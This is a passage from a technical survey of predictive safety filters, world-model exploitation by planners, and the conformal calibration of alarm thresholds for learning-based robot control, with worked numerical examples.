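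### Keeping the plan where the ensemble agrees

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a filter named UPSi. Like Infoprop, UPSi separates noise from disagreement. It measures the certainty of a prediction by the share of noise in the total variance, written $K$ in Infoprop and $G$ here. A value near 1 normally means the networks agree. The certain set contains every state-action pair for which $G$, averaged over the state variables, is at least a threshold $\xi$. The drone in gusty wind, where this factor was 0.8, would pass a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 0.9.

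The average can be high even when the prediction for one variable is completely unreliable. UPSi's drone experiment used 12 state variables and a threshold of 0.9. If $G$ is 1 for 11 variables and 0 for the twelfth, the average is 0.92 and the prediction passes. $G$ also approaches 1 if the networks greatly overestimate the noise, which Chua and colleagues found can happen far from the training data.

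Inside the certain set, UPSi treats the combined mean as correct and builds a tube around it from the noise alone. With one state variable, the tube is an interval around the predicted value. If its half-width is $r$ now, the half-width after the next step is

$$r' = |F|\,r + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\sigma + e, \qquad e = \tfrac{1}{2}c\,r^2 + \ell\sqrt{\epsilon}\,r.$$

The factor $F$ is how much one step stretches a deviation from the plan, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is the number of standard deviations the tube must cover. The term $e$ is needed because $F$ comes from a linear approximation of the dynamics. The size of $e$ depends on a limit $c$ on how sharply the dynamics curve and a limit $\ell$ on how fast the noise changes with the state.

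Suppose a robot's sideways position is uncertain by ±0.20 m, with $F = 1.1$, $\sigma = 0.05$ m, $\sqrt{\epsilon} = 2$, $c = 0.5$ per metre and $\ell = 0.05$.

| Part of the new half-width | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Stretched old uncertainty | 1.1 × 0.20 | 0.22 |
| New noise | 2 × 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Curved dynamics | ½ × 0.5 × 0.20² | 0.01 |
| Changing noise | 0.05 × 2 × 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Total | | 0.35 |

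If a wall is 0.33 m from the centre of the new interval, the filter rejects the plan. Without the linearization term, the half-width would be 0.32 m and the plan would pass. The full method can include feedback, which makes small corrections that pull the robot back towards the plan. If these corrections reduce $F$ from 1.1 to 0.6, the tube grows more slowly, although they also increase $e$ slightly.

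UPSi adds the certainty constraint to the optimization problem, so every state in the tube must belong to the certain set. No reward can compensate for leaving the set, as it could with a soft penalty. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the certainty $G$ changes by at most 0.2 per metre. In a tube with a half-width of 0.35 m, $G$ could fall by 0.07 between the centre and the edge, so it must be at least 0.97 at the centre. The published formula instead keeps the centre at least 0.07 m inside the certain set, which is less than the half-width, so part of the tube could still lie outside. The formula covers the whole tube only if the limit on how fast $G$ can change is at least 1 per unit of distance.

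### Letting the terminal set grow

Every plan has to end in the terminal set, so a small set limits how far the agent can go. UPSi starts with a terminal set in which a simple controller keeps the system safe. After each training episode, it adds the tubes of all successful plans to the set. From any state in these tubes, a checked plan leads back into the old set. With a horizon of ten steps, the terminal set can grow by up to ten steps per episode. After three episodes, it may include states 30 steps from the original region, even though the filter never plans more than ten steps ahead.

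This chain can fail if an early model wrongly certified a state as safe, because later plans may end in that state. XMPSC reduces this risk by using an estimate of the safe set from several rounds earlier. In its tests, using an older estimate led to fewer violations but also less reward.

### What the guarantee assumes

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove recursive feasibility under seven assumptions:

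1. An initial controller keeps the system in a safe starting region, and its data make the ensemble certain there.
2. In the certain set, the ensemble never underestimates the noise.
3. In the certain set, the ensemble's combined prediction has negligible bias.
4. More data never makes the noise estimates worse or the certain set smaller.
5. The dynamics, the noise and the certainty change smoothly, within fixed limits.
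6. The terminal controller keeps sufficiently narrow tubes narrow and inside the terminal set.
7. After each step, the shifted plan's new tube is no wider at any moment than the old one.

The third assumption matters most because it treats agreement among the networks as evidence that they are right, and they can all be wrong in the same way, as in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. There, UPSi would draw a narrow tube around the wrong path. A bias of 2 cm per step shifts the path by 30 cm over 15 steps, and the tube doesn't account for that shift.

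Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that bias is typically negligible if the networks are large enough to represent the dynamics, though the networks in their filter experiments had only two layers of 16 neurons. Gronauer and colleagues limited their networks to 20 neurons per layer because larger networks slow the optimization.

The seventh assumption stands in for a step that would otherwise have to be proved. True reachable sets fit inside each other automatically, because anything that can happen from the new state was already possible before, but approximate tubes around a new centre may not. A tube of ±0.30 m is narrower than one of ±0.35 m, but if its centre has moved by 0.10 m, it reaches 0.40 m from the old centre on one side. So even with this assumption, the new tube may violate a constraint that the old one satisfied.

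### Testing the tube against 100,000 simulations

To test the tube formula, Frauenknecht and colleagues trained five larger networks on 30,000 simulated runs of a cart balancing a pole. They then simulated the true system with feedback 100,000 times from the same starting state, and the trajectories stayed inside the predicted ellipsoids.

This supports the formula under favourable conditions. The limits on curvature and noise were known, and the data were plentiful. The test used only one starting state and one sequence of planned actions. It also assumed that the model was inside its certain set, so it did not check whether that set excludes bad predictions, which is what UPSi adds to earlier filters.

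### Testing a simplified filter

The filter that Frauenknecht and colleagues tested during learning omits several parts of the theory, and they state that this breaks the formal guarantees:

- It leaves out the linearization term and adds variances instead of half-widths. In the example with the wall, this gives ±0.24 m instead of ±0.35 m.
- It checks certainty only at the centre of the tube.
- It uses no feedback to keep the system close to the plan.
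- It replaces the terminal set with a simple shape around the starting points of successful plans. This shape may include states from which no plan has ever succeeded.
- Its constraints are soft, so a plan may break them at a high cost.
- If the solver fails, the filter uses the stored plan. When that runs out, it executes the agent's own action unfiltered, because the initial controller may not work everywhere in the enlarged terminal set.

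The tubes were also small. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest covering, for example, 99% of the predicted distribution, but their settings covered 95% for the cart, 70% for the pendulum and 40% for the drone. The drone's 40% still gives a wide margin because, with 12 variables, an ellipsoid with that coverage extends 3.2 standard deviations in every direction and leaves only about 0.07% of the distribution beyond a single flat boundary. The pendulum's ellipsoid extends 1.6 standard deviations and leaves about 6%.

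The experiments compared UPSi with XMPSC on three simulated tasks, with eight training runs each. The pendulum had to swing upright without entering a forbidden range of angles, the cart had to balance a pole while moving 1 m to the right, and the drone had to rise by half a metre without tilting more than 10 degrees. UPSi had fewer constraint violations than XMPSC, especially with the cart and the drone. It earned about as much reward as XMPSC and two unfiltered learning methods.

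| Measure | Filter | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with no solution | UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| | XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed | UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| | XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Seconds per optimization | UPSi | 0.04–0.10 | 0.27–1.7 | 10–26 |
| | XMPSC | 0.25–0.96 | 0.41–9.1 | 4.7–37 |

The solver failed less often with UPSi, even though UPSi's certainty constraint rules out more plans. UPSi also changed more actions, including at least 81% of them with the drone. Unlike the hopping robot with the fixed-fallback shield, the agent could still do its task, because a predictive filter makes the smallest change it can.

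Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that UPSi did better because XMPSC has no protection against model exploitation. This is plausible, but they did not test UPSi without its certainty constraint. The two filters also differ in their tubes, their solvers and how they enlarge the terminal set. Frauenknecht and colleagues also tuned UPSi's settings for these tasks, but ran XMPSC with the settings from its original paper.

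Neither filter is fast enough for a real drone, which would crash well before a ten-second calculation finished. UPSi can run up to 25 times per second on the pendulum.

### Planning for every model that fits the data

UPSi excludes regions where its models disagree. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a Gaussian process to define a set of dynamics models consistent with the data. A plan must satisfy the constraints and return to a safe set under every model in that set.

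Suppose a delivery robot is at the edge of an unfamiliar courtyard. Its possible models predict different amounts of slowing on the gravel, but the robot avoids every obstacle under all of them. The method of Prajapat and colleagues can let the robot cross, while UPSi would keep it out until UPSi's networks agree. XMPSC could also let it cross, but it would check only five models.

The method, called SageDynX, also makes the robot explore. An exploratory plan must be safe under every model and lead to a poorly understood state under at least one of them. The robot either reaches that state and collects useful data there, or ends up elsewhere, which shows that that model was wrong somewhere along the way. The robot always has a safe way back, but normally keeps going without using it.

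Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays safe throughout and learns a nearly optimal policy in finite time without resets. The noise limits how close to optimal the policy can get. The proof requires a known upper bound on the complexity of the true dynamics, as measured by the kernel. If that bound is too low, the set of possible models may exclude the true dynamics. The agent must also start in a safe set within which it can steer to any state, and the model must already be accurate there. If the dynamics amplify differences between states, the bound on learning time grows exponentially with the horizon.

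In simulations of a racing car and a drone in disturbed air, SageDynX came about ten times closer than two comparison methods to the performance of a controller that knew the true dynamics. One of these methods never learned, and the other explored before pursuing its task. Planning took SageDynX about 32 milliseconds per step for the car. It could not check every possible model, so it planned with a finite sample of them. The comparison did not measure how often such a sample misses a danger.

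### When the policy proposes several manoeuvres

Staying close to a single proposed action can leave a machine safe but stuck. Suppose a car's policy prefers a parking space on the right but would also accept one on the left. If a wall blocks the way to the right, an ordinary filter may simply stop the car in front of it. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, let the policy propose several manoeuvres, each with a weight $\alpha_m$, a predicted path $\mu_m$ and a covariance $\Sigma_m$. Their filter picks the permitted path $x$ that maximises

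$$\sum_m \alpha_m\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of a normal distribution. The path can follow a less preferred manoeuvre if the favourite is blocked, and the computer solves only one optimization problem per step.

Jun and Joa tested the filter in 100 simulated parking scenarios, half of them with a wall blocking the preferred side.

| Filter | Parked, 1 s horizon | Parked, 2 s horizon |
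|---|---|---|
| Follows only the preferred manoeuvre | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Filters four manoeuvres separately | 0 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| Considers all four together | 98 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

None of the filtered cars hit anything, so the results differ only in how often they got stuck. It took about 80 milliseconds per step to consider the manoeuvres together, compared with 237 to 351 milliseconds to filter them separately.

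These tests show little about errors in learned dynamics, because the filter used a known vehicle model and did not account for uncertainty. The filter also has no terminal set, and Jun and Joa acknowledge that it does not guarantee recursive feasibility. The parking tests were unlikely to reveal this weakness because the simulated car changed speed within a tenth of a second, so it could stop within 0.3 m even from its top speed of 3 m/s. If a car needed 10 m to stop, the same filter could steer it into an unavoidable crash.

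## How planners find the errors in a model

UPSi confines its plans to states where its ensemble's predictions agree, because a planner that can search anywhere tends to pick plans that the model scores wrongly. The planner ranks plans only by their predicted scores, so a plan can come first because it is good or because its score is too high. A longer search finds more plans of both kinds.

### Why the winning plan tends to be overrated

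Suppose every plan is worth 10, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each plan's predicted score is right on average, but the highest predicted score is usually too high, and the error grows as the planner compares more plans. The highest score averages 11.5 among 10 plans, 12.5 among 100, and 13.2 among 1,000, although all the plans are equally good.

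The general argument is short. Let $J(a)$ be the score that plan $a$ would really earn, $\hat J(a)$ its predicted score, and $e(a) = \hat J(a) - J(a)$ the model's error. The planner picks the plan $\hat a$ with the highest predicted score, while $a^*$ is the plan that is really best. Since $\hat J(\hat a) \ge \hat J(a^*)$,

$$e(\hat a) - e(a^*) \;\ge\; J(a^*) - J(\hat a) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The middle expression is what the planner loses by choosing the wrong plan. If the model is right on average about every fixed plan, then $e(a^*)$ averages zero, and the model overrates the chosen plan by at least this loss on average. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a driving planner. This overrating is a form of the optimizer's curse (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The loss depends on the errors at only two plans, so a low average error over all plans does little to limit it.

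Selection affects safety constraints in the same way. If each unsafe plan has a 1% chance of passing the constraint by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 unsafe plans passes, and at least one of 1,000 almost always does. A stop trigger that fires only when the planner finds no acceptable plan can therefore fail to fire because the planner checked more plans. In practice, similar plans share errors, which weakens the effect, but samplers also concentrate on the plans that look best.

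### A longer search can make a plan worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in world models that other researchers had released. In their Wall task, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms to reach the position shown in a goal image. The planner used the cross-entropy method. In each of 30 iterations, it drew 300 sequences of 25 actions and refitted its distribution to the 30 sequences whose predicted final states were closest to the goal in latent space. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every iteration, always from the same start, on 148 problems.

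The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 60 iterations, the success rate was down to 0.28. Of the 122 problems that the planner solved at some iteration, its final plan failed on 64. In all 61 cases where the researchers could compare the two plans, the model rated the failing plan above the working one that the search had discarded.

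To see why, the researchers executed 50 candidates from single iterations. On average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was real at iteration 10, but only 44% was real at iteration 20. The rest was model error. The real share probably fell because candidates become more alike as the search narrows. If the standard deviation is 2 for their true costs and 1 for the model's errors, then 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of a predicted difference is real. If the standard deviation of the true costs falls to 0.5 and the errors stay the same, only 20% is real.

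A fault in the training data largely explains the Wall results. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions, so the model predicted that actions would move the agent half as far as they did. The planner exploited this error by choosing oversized actions. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success after 30 iterations rose to 0.82. An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem, because the faulty model's error on held-out data looked normal.

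Without such a fault, the effect is often smaller. When a robot arm had to move a cube, the success rate fell only from 0.68 to 0.64. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved along the way. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of them lost none.

### Scores that miss the bad plans

A stop trigger could in principle catch a plan that the search has spoiled. Tian and colleagues tested several scores on problems that the planner had solved at an earlier iteration. Some of the later plans for these problems still worked, and others had started to fail. The table gives each score's AUROC, which is the probability that a failing plan scores higher than a working one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

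| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores use only the forecast, which the planner has already optimized to look like success. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end as close to the training data as a real image is. Seo and colleagues' simulated car had the same problem when its model predicted a jump to a familiar, safe place. A trigger that checks only whether the predicted outcome looks good and familiar would miss most of these failures.

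This test did not include ensemble disagreement among its scores. Tian and colleagues tried it only as a penalty during planning, using the released prediction network and four retrained ones. On Wall, the penalty raised success from 0.39 to 0.61, so the disagreement contained useful information. The experiment doesn't show how well disagreement would work as an alarm on the finished plan.

Limiting the actions to the range in the training data was not enough either. It raised success on Wall to 0.52 but lowered it on the two other tasks. The failing plans for the robot arm mostly used ordinary actions, in combinations whose outcomes the model predicted badly.

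### Reading the actions back from the forecast

Among the repairs that left the world model unchanged, what Tian and colleagues call the round-trip check worked best on Wall. It tests whether a forecast is consistent with the actions that supposedly produced it. An inverse-dynamics network $g$ takes two successive latent states and estimates the sum of the actions that led from one to the other. It estimates only the sum because the world model predicts one latent state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same place. For example, moving right by 2, 0, 1, 1 and 0 units ends in the same place as moving right by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and both blocks sum to 4.

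For a plan of $H$ blocks, the check computes

$$r = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\| g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \big\|^2,$$

where $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the planned actions in block $t$. If a block asks for a total movement of 10 but the predicted states look like a movement of 6, that block contributes 16. The planner adds $r$ to the predicted cost, with a weight that adapts to how much the two quantities vary among the candidates.

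On Wall, the check raised the success rate after 30 iterations from 0.39 to 0.76 without retraining the world model. On the robot-arm task, the success rate rose from 0.64 to 0.79. The network added 0.2% to 3.1% to the planning time. For the six combinations that had lost few or no problems, the check did not significantly improve success, and in one case the rate fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Designers therefore need to know first whether a planner loses problems. Executing its plan after every iteration on about 50 test problems can show this, but it requires a simulator or a setting where failures are harmless.

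The planner may eventually find ways around the check too. With 60 iterations instead of 30, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on Wall but did not fall on the robot-arm task.

A good penalty may not be a good stop trigger, because a penalty only has to be larger for bad candidates than for good ones within the same problem, while a trigger needs one threshold that works across all problems. Tian and colleagues did not test $r$ as a stop trigger.

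Replanning can hide the problem. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations and lets the agent plan again from where it ends up. After two plans, the ordinary planner solved 88% of the problems, compared with 89% with the check. With only the first plan, it solved 54%, compared with 66% with the check. A second attempt can make up for a misjudged plan, but there may not be one if, for example, a car misjudges its braking distance.

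### An alarm tested on the planner's own collisions

Qu and colleagues' results show how a planner's selection of actions can make a collision warning less reliable, even if the warning performs very well on recorded data. Their driving planner includes a network that predicts the probability of a collision within 1.6 seconds. They tested it on 450 recorded collisions in the driving simulator CARLA, giving the world model the driver's actual actions. From one second before impact, the predicted probability was above 50% in 95% to 97% of cases. In 4,500 decisions from uneventful driving, it never exceeded 29%.

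The planner then drove by itself, using the same kind of prediction to avoid risky plans, and collided 68 times while moving. In the last 1.6 seconds before impact, the predicted collision probability for its chosen plan exceeded 50% in only 4% of the collisions with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians. The median probability stayed below 2% until impact.

Selection explains at least part of this drop. The planner rejects plans for which the network predicts a collision, so the collisions that still happen are mostly those the network failed to predict. Other differences between the two tests probably contributed. The recorded collisions came from the network's training data. The first test also used the actions that had led to the crash, while the second used a plan that the car might still have changed.

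The predicted risk was still usually higher in the moments before a collision than in uneventful driving, with an AUROC of 0.89 two seconds before impact and 0.95 just before it. It stayed below 4% at every decision in uneventful driving, so a much lower threshold might have caught more collisions. But a designer who had chosen the 50% threshold from the recorded crashes would have expected the alarm to miss almost no collisions, and it missed almost all of them. An alarm therefore has to be tested on plans that the planner itself has selected.

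### Why an imperfect model must misrank some policies

Better models reduce these errors, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that they cannot remove exploitation entirely. The paper defines it by ranking. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward that policy $\pi$ really earns, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the average that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

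$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

In the delivery example, the model predicted a reward of 10 for the corridor and 30 for the courtyard. If gravel cuts the courtyard's real reward to 8, the model ranks the routes in the wrong order. If the real reward is 20, the prediction is far off but the ranking is still right, so these two routes do not make the model exploitable.

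The main theorem covers any set of policies that includes some policy and all small variations of its action probabilities. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly, it rates them all equal, or they all really earn the same. Apart from these exceptions, the theorem rules out a model whose ranking is wrong only in ties, such as one that rates two policies equal when one is really better.

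The proof is based on how small changes to a policy affect its predicted and real values. If some change raises the predicted value and lowers the real one, the policies before and after it form a misranked pair. If no such change exists, the two values always rise and fall together, and the rankings must be identical. The result still holds if the set contains only nearly optimal policies, so training an agent well does not avoid the problem. It does not cover short lists of options, so a model may well rank 128 particular plans correctly.

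Many of these reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore also asks when a model is safe from reversals in which both gaps, the real one and the predicted one, exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, which gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Let $\delta$ be the largest amount by which the model misstates the probability of any outcome of a single step. No such reversal exists if the effective horizon is at most

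$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For a tolerance of 1, the reward of one perfect step, this simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$.

| Model error $\delta$ | Safe effective horizon at tolerance 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.001 | about 33 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |

The error in the total reward can grow with the square of the horizon, so a model that is ten times as accurate allows a horizon only about three times as long. In the worst case the error grows exactly this fast, but a particular model may do much better.

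The error measure suits some systems badly because it ignores how close a wrong prediction is to the true outcome. If a machine always moves to one exact position and the model always predicts the position next to it, the model assigns the true outcome zero probability. Then $\delta = 1$, and the safe horizon at tolerance 1 is only two steps. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, so they do not directly cover most robots.

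### What misranking means for a safety constraint

A safety constraint compares a forecast with a fixed limit, so it can fail even when the model ranks plans correctly. Suppose three plans would actually leave a car −2 m, −1 m and 1 m from a traffic queue, and the model adds 3 m to each, predicting 1 m, 2 m and 4 m. The ranking is correct, but all three plans pass a constraint that the first two break, and a trigger based on the forecast does not fire. A model that swaps the order of two safe plans, on the other hand, is exploitable but causes no danger. The inevitability theorem therefore does not prove that an agent will break a constraint, and an agent that stays within the safe horizon may still break one.

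The ranking result applies more directly when the designer expresses danger as a negative reward, but this widens the range of rewards. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a collision has a reward of −1,000, the designer has to divide all rewards by 1,001 to use the formula. A tolerance of 1 then corresponds to 1,001 original units, so the formula no longer rules out a reversal as large as a collision. To rule out reversals of more than one original unit with a model error of 0.01, the designer needs $\varepsilon \approx 0.001$, and the safe horizon shrinks to about 1.1 steps.

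A trigger that compares the value of continuing with the value of stopping also relies on a ranking. If the model ranks the two in the wrong order, the trigger raises a false alarm or misses a real one. The inevitability theorem does not apply when there are only two options, so the model may always rank them correctly. The safe-horizon formula applies, but only to large reversals.

### A wall that the test runs never hit

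A model can also be exactly right almost everywhere and still lead to a bad plan. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies code world models, which are programs written by a language model to predict the next state. A program passes the acceptance test if it reproduces a sample of recorded steps. In one simulated task, a cart can collect a small reward on the left or a large one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the large one. The test runs use random actions and rarely reach the wall.

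If a fraction $r$ of random runs hits the wall, then $N$ independent runs all miss it with probability

$$(1-r)^N.$$

With the wall at position 8, about 1.14% of runs hit it, so a test of 40 runs has a 63% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 400 runs. Stricter accuracy requirements do not help, because a program that omits the wall is still exactly right on every step that does not touch the wall.

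Aguilar Martín gave a sampling planner a model without the wall. In all 20 episodes at each of seven wall positions, the planner drove the cart into the wall and kept it there. The model predicted that the cart would pass straight through, so the planner chose the same useless plan at every step. With the wall at position 8, it earned 0.02 points on average, compared with 17.77 for a planner with the correct model.

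Two versions of GPT-5.4 wrote programs from a task description that left out the wall. In all 20 separate samples without a collision, the program had no wall, passed the test and left the cart stuck. When the sample included a collision and the wall was at position 8, both versions wrote the correct rule every time. With the wall at position 4, at least one program contained only a patch fitted to the collisions in its sample, and it failed the test. For obstacles that covered a two-dimensional region, none of the 156 attempts across several experiments produced a program with the correct rule.

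Such errors are particularly hard to find around abrupt contacts. Aguilar Martín proves that if neither the real dynamics nor the model magnifies differences between inputs by more than a factor $L$, an error of size $\eta$ at one point exceeds the test's tolerance $\varepsilon$ everywhere within a distance of $(\eta - \varepsilon)/2L$. With an error of 4.2, a tolerance of 0.01 and $L = 5$, that distance is 0.42, and a test at any point within it will reveal the error. But a wall stops a moving cart at once, so no finite $L$ applies and the proof doesn't guarantee such a region.

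A stop trigger based on this forecast would not fire before the collision, because every earlier prediction is correct. Comparing several programs would not help if they all use the same equations and omit the wall. Separately trained neural networks might make different predictions beyond the wall, where they have little data, and a certainty constraint could then keep the planner away.

Aguilar Martín also tested a fix that changes the planner but not the model. When the cart doesn't end up where the model predicted, the planner places a fence at the predicted position and cuts off any later imagined path that crosses it. For the cart and for a pendulum with a hard stop, one contact was enough in all 11 settings. With the wall at position 8, the planner lost 70% of the correct planner's advantage over random driving, instead of all of it. For the pendulum, the loss was between 11% and 21%.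 Most of the remaining loss came from the time before the first contact.

The fix worked less well for a vehicle moving in two dimensions with two round patches that trapped it at their edge. With the patches at three increasing distances, the vehicle got stuck in 0, 2 and 7 of 20 episodes. When a fence is right beside the vehicle, it cuts off every candidate path at the first step. The planner then compares only distances to the nearest fence, which don't show whether a path leads around the patch or through it. In one episode, it placed 24 fences in a row at the same point. Aguilar Martín suggests also using the direction away from the fence, but has not tested this.

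As a safety measure, fencing has the same weakness as Cao and Bansal's error check, because the agent has to meet the hazard before it can react. That is acceptable if the first contact only wastes time, but not if the contact itself is the failure. The stuck vehicle was at least easy to detect. A simple reactive trigger that stops the agent after two failed predictions at the same place would almost immediately have ended the episode that produced 24 identical fences.

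### Gradient planners and sampling planners

A planner that follows gradients through the model can move directly towards whatever raises the predicted score, so it might be expected to exploit errors more than one that draws random sequences. Younger tested this by subtracting the reward the robot received from the reward the model had predicted for the plan. The difference measures how much the model overestimated the reward of the plans each planner chose.

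Depending on the planner, the model overestimated the reward by 2.05 to 2.19 points with a 10-step horizon, 2.20 to 2.44 with 20 steps, and 2.41 to 2.56 with 30. The gradient planner that started from a sampled plan had an overestimate within the samplers' range at 10 and 20 steps and 0.02 points above it at 30, a difference that could easily be chance. The version that started from its own previous plan had the largest overestimate of any planner at 20 and 30 steps.

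Most of this optimism probably came from the estimate of later reward, not from exploitation. Younger trained that estimate to reflect the better actions in the data, which raises predictions for every planner. Comparing planners is therefore more informative than looking at the overall level of optimism, and the comparison gives no evidence that gradients made exploitation worse. The gradient planner also limited how far each update could change the plan, which may have kept it out of regions where the model predicts badly. An average over many plans can still hide a few dangerous errors.

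How much a planner exploits model errors may depend more on how far it searches than on its search method. When Aguilar Martín replaced the random sampler with one version of the cross-entropy method, the missing wall had almost no effect on the cart's performance. That planner simulated crossing the wall less often, so it seldom found the false reward behind it. But in Tian and colleagues' experiments, the same general method exploited its model heavily. Limiting how far a planner searches is not a safe substitute for a better model, because the planner can also miss real rewards and escape routes.

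A model sometimes still predicts a violation in the plan that the planner selects. In Younger's tests, nearly all violations followed a plan that broke the safety constraint even in the model, whereas Qu and colleagues' network rarely predicted the planner's own collisions. Younger's planners often found no plan that satisfied the constraint. In those cases, the search had not found a model error that made a dangerous plan look safe, so the predicted violation still served as a warning.

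## Setting the alarm threshold and checking forecasts against events

Conformal calibration is a statistical method that derives the alarm threshold from scores on held-out data, so designers don't have to guess one. A guessed threshold of 50% failed in Qu and colleagues' driving tests.

### Calibrating on held-out trajectories

Suppose a robot has 99 recorded trajectories that played no part in training its models. The designer gives each trajectory a single score, such as the highest ensemble disagreement along it, and sorts the scores from low to high. With $N$ trajectories and an error level $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

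$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 trajectories and an error level of 5%, $k = 0.95 \times 100 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any model and any score, as long as the trajectories are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Single steps are not exchangeable, because each depends on the steps before it. Seo and colleagues therefore used whole trajectories to calibrate UNISafe, their filter that treats unreliable predictions as failures.

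The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might draw. With one set of 99, there is a 2.5% chance that the true rate is above 10%. The Jenga robot had only 30 calibration trajectories and an error level of 10%, which leaves a 4% chance that the true rate is above 20%.

In simulation, UNISafe scores a trajectory by the 95th percentile of its ensemble disagreement instead of the maximum, because disagreement is noisy and a threshold high enough to stay above every spike let too many unfamiliar transitions through. This loosens the guarantee, which now covers at least 95% of the steps in at least 95% of new trajectories of familiar transitions. A 200-step trajectory can contain ten false alarms and still count as a success.

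### Why the guarantee does not cover missed alarms

Conformal calibration of this kind limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed alarms, because the calibration set contains no unfamiliar data. A random number used as the uncertainty score would meet the 5% guarantee on false alarms and still miss about 95% of dangers.

Seo and colleagues tested how much the exact threshold matters by shifting the calibrated value by 0.3 in each direction. They used the simulated car whose training drives never entered the failure set.

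| Threshold | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 stricter | 85% | 96% |
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| 0.3 looser | 98% | 43% |

The stricter threshold reduced the share of safe states correctly identified by eight percentage points, while the looser one reduced the share of unsafe states correctly identified by 52 points. Calibration worked well here, but familiar drives alone could not have shown how close the threshold was to missing so many unsafe states.

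A designer who has recordings of failures can calibrate on those instead, which does limit missed alarms. Kim and colleagues did this for the robot that tilted a bottle of rice. For each action sequence that had caused a spill, they recorded the highest spill probability the world model predicted. With 19 such sequences and an error level of 10%, the threshold would be the second-lowest of these probabilities. The alarm would miss a new spill only if the spill's highest predicted probability ranked among the lowest two of all 20.

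This guarantee can require blocking many safe actions. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their maze filters on 598 dangerous actions and measured how many safe actions each filter blocked.

| Permitted share of missed dangers | Safe actions blocked, world model's latent state | Safe actions blocked, separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

The limit also applies only if new dangers resemble the recorded ones and occur in the same proportions. A filter can meet the limit overall and still miss many dangers of one rare kind, as the world-model filter did with the block in the maze.

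### How lookahead multiplies false alarms

A forecast gives the trigger many chances to fire. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a 20-step plan triggers one with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

Errors at neighbouring steps tend to be similar, which usually lowers this figure. It would be 1% if all 20 steps always crossed the threshold together. But an agent that replans at every step makes 100 such forecasts in a 100-step run, so even a small alarm rate per plan can stop most runs.

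One remedy is to divide the error level among the steps. For a limit of 5% per plan, each of the 20 steps gets 0.25%, which requires at least 399 calibration scores. A less wasteful remedy is to calibrate the quantity the trigger uses, such as the highest disagreement across a whole forecast or across all the forecasts in a run. Both remedies raise the threshold, so the trigger misses more real dangers.

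The calibration scores should also come from forecasts. Recorded steps start from real observations, but the later steps of a forecast start from predicted states, where disagreement may be higher even when nothing is wrong.

### When the planner or the shield changes the data

The ranking argument fails if new trajectories come from a different source than the recorded ones. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the world model stays the same, because a new policy visits different states and the model's typical errors change. The paper's remedy gives more weight to calibration data from states the new policy would visit more often. The designer has to estimate those weights, and errors in them weaken the guarantee.

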